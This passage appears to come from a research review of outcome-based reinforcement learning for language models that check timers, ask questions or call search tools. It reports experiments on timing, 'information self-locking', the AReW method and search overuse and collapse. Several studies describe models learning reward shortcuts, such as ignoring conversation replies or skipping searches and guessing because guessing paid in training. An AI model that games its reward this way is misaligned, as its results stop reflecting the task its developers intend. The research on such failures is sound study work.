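The model that had to meet the budget lost only about two points of accuracy and wrote more when the budget was larger. Its reward is the same for a late answer as for a long job that doesn't fit the budget, so the best policy depends on the budget. The tasks also differ, since the mathematics model could apparently shorten its reasoning greatly without losing accuracy, while Countdown requires a search that often exceeds the budget.

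### Models that have to call a timer

Ma and colleagues' experiment most resembles the clock task, because on its reasoning problems the model had to call a tool to check the time. The prompt told models to manage their time, and late answers counted as wrong. When the limit was three-quarters of the time a model would normally take, the rate of timer use varied widely.

| Model | Used the timer, science questions | On time | Used the timer, mathematics | On time |
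|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 43% | 100% | 75% |
| GPT-5.1 | 8% | 48% | 8% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94% | 36% | 66% | 48% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8% | 18% | 6% | 38% |
| TimelyLM-8B | 100% | 52% | 100% | 56% |

The researchers trained TimelyLM-8B from Qwen3-8B. Checking the timer wasn't enough to finish on time. On the science questions, Qwen3-8B checked it almost every time but was late more often than GPT-5.1, which rarely checked it. The models differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from the table how much the timer helped any one of them.

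Ma and colleagues first taught Qwen3-8B to use the timer by training it to imitate a million examples from a larger model. They then trained two versions further. One was rewarded only for correctness. The other, which became TimelyLM-8B, received no reward for a late answer, a fixed reward for finishing on time, and more for a correct answer, plus a bonus for using more of the available time.

| On-time answers | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Science questions | Easier mathematics |
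|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| After imitation | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Then correctness only | 33.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| Then penalty for lateness | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

Rewarding correctness alone undid all or most of the improvement on both sets of mathematics problems. As in Singh's experiment, this is expected when lateness does not affect the reward. The differences are small in absolute terms, however. If the AIME test had 30 problems, as one year's competition does, the fall from 46.7% to 33.3% amounts to four problems.

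The paper doesn't report how often the model called the timer after training on correctness alone, so the model may have stopped checking or may have kept checking and ignored the result. In the clock task, stopping would lower x, the rate of reading, and ignoring the result would lower q, the probability of making the right choice afterwards. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model would discover the timer by itself, because this one had already learned to call the tool by imitation.

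More recent models can also misuse a clock that they have to choose to check. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work on tasks for a set length of time, rather than finish by a deadline. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Fable 5.1 in 4%. When asked to spend 75 seconds on one question, Fable 5.1 thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, started counting from then and answered after 15 minutes. On another question, it had an answer after about 20 seconds and kept checking the clock until the time was up.

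The agents also got the time without calling the clock. When estimating how long a finished task had taken, GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07. After the researchers removed timestamps and similar clues from the record, the factor rose to 5.38. A low rate of clock calls could therefore mean that an agent was reading the time from its logs. The evaluation tested finished products, so it can't show which part of their training produced these behaviors.

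No study appears to have tested this directly. Such a test would train an agent on final results alone, in a task where it must act to read a clock and where reading is known to be worthwhile, and would report how often the agent reads it. The Queue of Cars could be adapted with small changes: hiding the time, adding an action that reveals it, and subtracting a small amount from the final reward for each use. Comparing agents that always see the time with agents that never do would give a rough estimate of how much knowing the time helps. Training a second group with the time visible at first, then hidden, would show whether agents fail to look because they don't know how to use the time.

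## Language models trained on final outcomes

A language model that has to ask questions before answering faces much the same problem as the agent with the clock. Outcome-based training scores only the model's final answer or result, so a good question earns no reward unless the model also uses the reply well. Unlike the agents in mazes, a language model can usually make some sense of a reply before this training starts.

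Researchers have used final outcomes to train language models that question patients, search for documents or clarify a user's request. Most of these models have between 3 billion and 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Some gathered less information as training went on, and others gathered more than they needed.

### Information self-locking

Zou and colleagues found that their models earned more reward without asking better questions, a failure they call information self-locking. They trace it to two abilities that depend on each other. Action selection is choosing what to ask or do next, which determines the evidence the model receives. Belief tracking is updating the model's view of the hidden facts after each reply. A good question earns no reward if the model misreads the reply, and a model that asks poor questions gets little practice using replies. Liu and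 colleagues designed DREAM around the same dependence in 2020.

Zou and colleagues measured the two abilities separately on two main tasks by making the model alternate between asking a question and writing down its current beliefs as numbers.

In preference estimation, the model must estimate how much a user cares about each of several attributes of films. It knows how every film scores on every attribute, and it starts by guessing a weight of 0.5 for each attribute. In each question, it picks two films and a few attributes and asks which film the user prefers on those attributes alone. If one film is 3 points funnier and the other has 3 points more action, the answer shows which of the two attributes the user values more. If one film is better on all the chosen attributes, the user will prefer it whatever the weights are, so the model learns nothing from the answer. A question therefore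 counts as informative only if each film is better on at least one chosen attribute. Belief tracking is measured by how much closer the model's weights move to the user's true weights. The final reward is 1 if the last guess is sufficiently better than the starting guess, and 0 otherwise.

In MediQ, the model reads a short description of a patient and a medical question with four possible answers. It can question the patient, played by another language model, for up to eight turns. It also rates its support for each answer from 0 to 1. The measure of action selection is the number of new clinical facts in each of the patient's replies. The measure of belief tracking is the change in the gap between the ratings of the correct answer and the highest-rated wrong answer. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer.

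When Zou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on these tasks with PPO, the reward rose and belief tracking improved slightly, but the informativeness of the model's questions stalled or fell. On a version of preference estimation with three attributes per question, the trained model scored 0.05 for informative questions, where 1 would mean that every question was informative.

### Two tests of the explanation

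Zou and colleagues first tested whether poor belief tracking hides the benefit of good questions. They held the questions and replies fixed and changed only the belief updates, which came either from the model itself or from a stronger updater, such as hand-written rules or a more capable language model. Informative questions correlated substantially more with reward under the stronger updater. With the model's own updates, reward was therefore a weak signal for training it to ask informative questions. Similarly, an agent that can't yet use a clock reading gains nothing by checking the clock.

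In the second test, Zou and colleagues measured how much the model relied on the patient's replies by replacing every reply in MediQ with "Unknown" and comparing the scores before and after training.

| | Real replies | Every reply "Unknown" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.25 | 30.50 | 10.75 |
| After training | 61.00 | 55.50 | 5.50 |

After training, removing the replies reduced performance by about half as much as before. The trained model also stayed closer to its first judgement, with a consistency score of 92.8, up from 78.7. Zou and colleagues conclude that training taught the model to rely on shortcuts that don't depend on the conversation.

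But perhaps the trained model needed the replies less. Before training, its score without them was only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. Training raised that score by 25 points, more than it raised the score with real replies, so the model may have learned to reason better from the initial description. Sticking to a first judgement is also more reasonable when that judgement is right more often.

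The test can't distinguish these explanations, because it measures only what the model gained from the questions it asked. Better questions might still have helped with the 39% of cases that the trained model got wrong. Finding out requires training a model that asks better questions and seeing whether it earns more.

### What the theorem adds

Zou and colleagues also derive a limit on how quickly a model can escape from self-locking. Let I be the informativeness of the model's questions, defined as how much a perfect reasoner who heard the replies would gain in confidence in the true answer over an episode. Let C be the model's belief tracking, defined as the sum of all the increases in its own confidence in the true answer, ignoring the decreases. When both are small, one training update with step size η can raise them by at most

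- informativeness: η · k₁ · C
- belief tracking: η · (k₂ · I + k₃ · C)

apart from terms that become negligible when η is small. The constants k₁, k₂ and k₃ depend on the task. A model with poor belief tracking can therefore improve its questions only slowly, and if its questions are also poor, its belief tracking improves slowly too.

The proof assumes that the same question always gets the same reply and that the gradients are bounded. It also makes these assumptions:

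- The expected reward depends only on the model's final confidence in the true answer. It never falls as that confidence rises, and it has no sudden jumps.
- The model's average movement away from the truth is the same whatever it asks.
- The average gain in confidence from one reply is at most a constant times C.
- The model never reaches a situation in which its questions are far more informative than they are overall.
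- Small differences in confidence now lead to only small differences later.

The theorem's result depends largely on the assumption about the gain from one reply, which already ties the benefit of any question to the model's present skill. The assumption about movement away from the truth excludes the clock task, where an agent can misread the clock only if it looks. The theorem therefore describes a weak incentive to ask good questions, whereas an unskilled agent in the clock task has an incentive not to look at all.

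The theorem guarantees a delay but doesn't show that the model stays stuck. If I and C both start no higher than L₀, they need at least about ln(L/L₀)/(ηm) updates to pass a higher level L, where m is the larger of k₁ and k₂ + k₃. This minimum grows slowly as the starting level falls. Starting ten times lower adds only 2.3/(ηm) updates, whereas an agent in the clock task that starts by reading a tenth as often needs ten times as many updates. The real delay may be much longer than the minimum, but Zou and colleagues' proof doesn't establish their claim that recovery is unlikely without intervention. The proof also considers the updates to each ability separately. In a language model, both abilities depend on the same weights, so training one can improve or worsen the other.

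### How AReW redistributes credit

Zou and colleagues' remedy, AReW, keeps the final reward but changes which steps receive credit for it. It works as follows:

1. The model completes an episode. The algorithm computes an advantage for each step from the final reward, as usual.
2. A simple rule labels each question +1 if it produced useful evidence and −1 if it didn't. In MediQ, a new question that the patient can answer gets +1, while a repeated question or one that gets the reply "Unknown" gets −1.
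3. In the full version, another rule labels each belief update. In preference estimation, an update after an informative question gets +1 if it moves the model's weights closer to the user's true ones and −1 if it moves them further away.
4. The algorithm divides a total of +1 equally among the steps with positive labels, and a total of −1 equally among those with negative labels.
5. It multiplies these shares by a chosen weight λ, adds them to the advantages and updates the model.

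In an episode with two useful questions and three useless ones, each useful question gains λ/2 and each useless one loses λ/3. These adjustments add up to zero, so they only move credit from the useless questions to the useful ones.

AReW makes no adjustment when all the labels in an episode are the same. Question labels alone would therefore change nothing in the clock task, where the agent can look only once. The method teaches a model which questions to ask, but it doesn't teach a model that never asks questions to start asking them. Preference estimation and MediQ don't test whether a model learns to start, because their prompts require a question in every other round and questions don't reduce the reward.

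The table shows average scores on seven tasks for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. FloDial is a troubleshooting task in which the model asks a customer yes-or-no questions to identify a fault.

| Task | Qwen, untrained | Outcome only | Full AReW | Llama, untrained | Outcome only | Full AReW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, 2 attributes per question | 15.0 | 24.0 | 49.3 | 18.0 | 27.3 | 54.7 |
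| Preferences, 3 attributes per question | 10.0 | 18.3 | 80.3 | 12.3 | 11.0 | 77.7 |
| Preferences, all 6 attributes | 4.2 | 32.0 | 44.5 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 54.7 |
| Preferences, all 8 attributes | 2.7 | 30.5 | 47.9 | 3.1 | 55.2 | 61.3 |
| MediQ | 39.0 | 50.5 | 61.3 | 35.3 | 63.5 | 70.8 |
| FloDial, easy | 24.3 | 37.3 | 41.0 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 44.3 |
| FloDial, hard | 13.3 | 21.3 | 42.3 | 17.3 | 31.0 | 49.0 |

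AReW improved the score on every task, and by more than 60 points for both models when each question covered three attributes. On that task, the Qwen model's score for informative questions rose from 0.05 to 0.83. Outcome-based training had therefore left the model with a shortcut policy when a much better one was available. It is also implausible here that the model needed the replies less, since it starts with no information about the individual user.

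The evidence is weaker for MediQ. The table gives 50.5 for the Qwen model after outcome-based training, but the test with "Unknown" replies gives 61.00, and Zou and colleagues don't explain the difference. If 61.00 is the right comparison, AReW added almost nothing for that model. The Llama model, however, gained about seven points.

Whether a model gets stuck may also depend partly on chance. Outcome-based training raised the Llama model's score to 55.2 with eight attributes but left it at 6.0 with six, although there is no obvious reason six should be harder.

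The other two tasks come from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. In one, a 14-billion-parameter model helps a customer with telephone problems, and either of them can make repairs. The model trained only on outcomes increasingly told the customer what to do and used its own tools less. After 70 training steps, its average reward was 0.20, compared with 0.50 for the model trained with AReW. In the other task, a 7-billion-parameter model works alone, and AReW raised its reward while reducing failed tool calls. The labels in that task come from tool errors and signs of progress, so the result shows that extra feedback helps but is weak evidence about information-gathering.

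### The need for a signal about good questions

AReW works only if something other than the final reward can identify informative questions. In preference estimation, simple arithmetic can identify them. In MediQ, a question is labelled informative if the simulated patient has an answer to it. With a real patient, the same rule would also label irrelevant questions informative, such as what he had for breakfast, because he could answer them. Labelling the belief updates usually also requires the true answer, which is available only during training.

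Training can still work when some labels are wrong. Zou and colleagues reversed randomly chosen labels in the task with three attributes per question. The score fell from 80.3 to 65.0 when they reversed 20% of the labels, and to 30.3 when they reversed half. With half reversed, the labels carry no information, yet the score was 12 points above that of outcome-based training. Random labels may have helped by adding variety, but scores may also differ greatly between runs. The score with 10% reversed was 40.0, lower than with 20%, which suggests that much of the variation is due to chance.

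Using the same labels as an ordinary bonus scored 73.7 when the labels were accurate, compared with 80.3 for AReW, so most of the improvement came from having the labels at all. With 20% of the labels reversed, the bonus scored 32.3 and AReW 65.0. AReW may tolerate errors better because, with AReW, a model can't collect more total credit by producing more steps with positive labels.

### Models that learned to ask better questions

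Outcome-based training doesn't always lead to self-locking. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to clarify requests for images. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed 1 to 15 details from each, and gave the model a short request based on the rest. The model asked a simulated user one question for each missing detail and then wrote a full description. Its reward was the share of the missing details that appeared in this description.

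The researchers also tested the model without letting it ask anything, which allows a comparison similar to the one with "Unknown" replies in MediQ.

| Missing details recovered | With questions | Without questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7% | 14.8% | 12.9 points |
| After training | 78.2% | 13.6% | 64.6 points |

The benefit of the replies grew fivefold during training here, whereas in MediQ it halved. This model became no better at guessing. The reward probably explains much of the difference, because each detail the model discovers can raise it separately, and using a reply requires little more than copying it into the description. In terms of the clock task, this model started with a high probability of using a reading correctly.

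Some of the gain may come from longer questions. The trained model's questions were 22 to 37 words longer than the original model's, and the replies were 7 to 10 words longer, so each exchange may have covered more. But in a study with 76 people, who could stop answering whenever they liked, the trained model produced images closer to the target with fewer questions and in less time.

The model was worse at deciding when to stop asking questions. When M R and colleagues let it choose how many to ask, it asked on average up to 4.8 fewer questions than there were missing details, depending on the version and the simulated user. The share of details it recovered then fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. Stopping early had no advantage, because questions didn't reduce the reward. But training had always fixed the number of questions, so the model had never been trained to make this decision.

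Other researchers have also trained models to ask more or better questions. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025), reinforcement learning raised a Qwen2.5 model's score on an ambiguous writing task from 0.50 to 0.65. Training the model to imitate example conversations instead lowered its score to 0.46, so exposure to good questions was not enough. *SpeakRL* (2025) reports that clarifying questions started at about ten tokens and became longer and more complete during training.

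Not all of these results show what a final reward can do by itself. *When and What to Ask* (2026), for example, scores each turn of a conversation by whether the model's questions cover the missing points. *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking* (2025), which trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, counts how often a model's first response is a clarifying question, which doesn't show whether the model can use the reply.

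### Searching more, and then not at all

*SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that outcome-based training made a model use a search engine more often to answer factual questions. Within 50 training steps, it was searching on almost every question, including those it could answer from memory. Eventually, about half of its searches came after it had found enough evidence.

Searching often helped the model answer correctly, and unnecessary searches didn't reduce its reward, so it had no incentive to avoid them. Singh's model similarly had no incentive to keep to its time budget.

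Tang and colleagues then subtracted a fixed penalty for searching. The number of searches fell sharply, but accuracy fell too, and training collapsed after about 250 steps. The penalty had also discouraged searches that the model needed.

Their own method, SAAS, estimates when searching is useful. For each training question, the current model makes several attempts with the search engine and several without it. The results determine the penalty:

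- If enough attempts without searching succeed, every search carries a penalty.
- If only attempts with searching succeed, the penalty applies only to searches beyond the smallest number that led to a correct answer.
- If the results are unclear, there is no penalty.

The comparison is a rough estimate of the value of information for that question. The comparison has to use the current model because this value changes during training. The share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. SAAS applies its penalties only to correct answers, and only after accuracy has stopped improving, so the model first learns to use what it finds.

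With Qwen2.5-3B, SAAS averaged 45.8% accuracy and 1.13 searches per question across seven question sets. Search-R1, a standard outcome-based method, averaged 41.2% and 1.47 searches. With the 7-billion-parameter version, SAAS scored 48.7% with 0.97 searches. The most accurate method in that comparison scored 49.8% but used 2.19 searches.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observed the opposite in *MultiAgent-OPD*. They used Qwen3-4B for every role in a team: a leader assigned searches, searchers wrote reports on what they found, and an answerer gave the final answer. In one version, the searchers learned only from whether the team's answer was correct.

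| Training step | Correct | Runs without a search | Runs that produced an answer | Correct among runs with an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27.0% | 1.2% | 64.8% | 42% |
| 200 | 30.9% | 0.4% | 78.8% | 39% |
| 300 | 26.0% | 0.5% | 49.9% | 52% |
| 400 | 21.8% | 100% | 99.3% | 22% |
| 500 | 19.2% | 100% | 99.5% | 19% |

Searching stopped completely between steps 300 and 400, although the searchers continued to write reports. A possible reason appears in the final column, which is calculated from the others. At step 300, the team was right about half the time when it answered, but half of its runs ended without an answer and so scored zero. When it didn't search, it nearly always answered, though usually incorrectly. Skipping the search is like the quick job, which always fits the time available. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of searching, because the runs that finished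 may have had easier questions.

Training also rewarded the team if any of five candidate answers was correct, while the tests allowed only one, so guessing was more likely to succeed in training than in the tests. Sun and colleagues don't isolate the cause, so neither explanation is certain. But not searching was clearly a poor policy, because the team had done better at step 200, and even the untrained team scored 28.6% on the final tests, against 17.8% for the trained team.

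A simpler arrangement, in which one searcher reported directly to the answerer, avoided the collapse. The same 4-billion-parameter model improved from 25.1% to 36.1% and continued to search. Its reward came mostly from correct answers, with a small bonus for searching. The full team did best, at 38.7%, when its searchers learned by imitating this simpler system. In the full team, a good search earns a reward only if the leader passes on the report and the answerer uses it, so the benefit of searching is harder to learn from the final result.

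Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied a Qwen2.5-3B search model rewarded only for correct answers in *Beyond Outcome Reward*. In 23.4% of its runs, the model failed to search, repeated a query or wrote an invalid one. It answered correctly in 19.8% of those runs, compared with 52.0% of the others, though hard questions may have caused both the search errors and the wrong answers.

Wang and colleagues reduced the share of faulty runs to 7.0% by training in two stages. They first rewarded the model for retrieving documents that contained the correct answer, and only later for giving that answer. DREAM trains the two skills in the opposite order. Starting with search probably works here because a language model can already read a document.

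Better searching doesn't guarantee a better answer. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) divides the errors of six search agents into those where the agent never found the evidence and those where it found the evidence but answered incorrectly. The number of searches didn't explain accuracy, because many later searches returned material the agents already had.

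### Calling a tool for the wrong reason

A model can also learn to search in response to an irrelevant feature of the question. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*Spurious Tool Use*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions, where web search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, where a Python interpreter is more useful. They rewarded only correct final answers. In each run, they added an irrelevant cue to all the factual questions, such as the label "REFERENCE" or an instruction about how to format the answer. They compared how often the model searched on mathematics problems with and without the cue.

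| Cue used in training | Harder problems: with cue | Without cue | Easier problems: with cue | Without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer format | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Web-index label | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| "REFERENCE" label | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |

In training, searching was useful for every question with the cue, so the model lost no reward by relying on it. This habit became a mistake only when the cue appeared on a mathematics problem. The final score may not reflect such mistakes, because the model can ignore the search results and still solve the problem.

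Cues that suggest programming, such as the heading of a code notebook, had little effect in the same design. When Yang and colleagues added them to the mathematics problems, the model didn't start using Python on factual questions. They think this is because the model improved on the factual questions during training but hardly at all on the mathematics, so it had not learned a reliable use of Python to associate with the cue. The meaning of the cue also matters, since searches on mathematics problems rose by at most 3.5 percentage points when they put the programming cues on factual questions instead.

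The effect also depended on how consistently the answer-format cue went with factual questions. Yang and colleagues varied the share of examples with the cue that were factual. At 80%, the cue still raised searches on the harder mathematics problems by 11.7 points. At 70%, it had no effect, and at 50% and 60% the increases were about 2 points or less. This suggests a threshold between 70% and 80%, but the evidence comes from one cue, one model and one 30-step training run per setting.

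Yang and colleagues added a tool-necessity reward to discourage these searches. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and each unnecessary call subtracted 0.5 from the reward, so a correct answer with two unnecessary calls earned nothing. With this change, the trained model searched on at most 0.3% of the mathematics problems, and its accuracy stayed about the same or improved.

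Yang and colleagues reported search rates, and the effects of the tool-necessity reward, only for mathematics problems. The model had no need to search on these, so every error was a needless call, and a model that had stopped searching altogether would have passed the test. Finding missed calls would require removing the cue from factual questions and counting how often the model failed to search when it should have.
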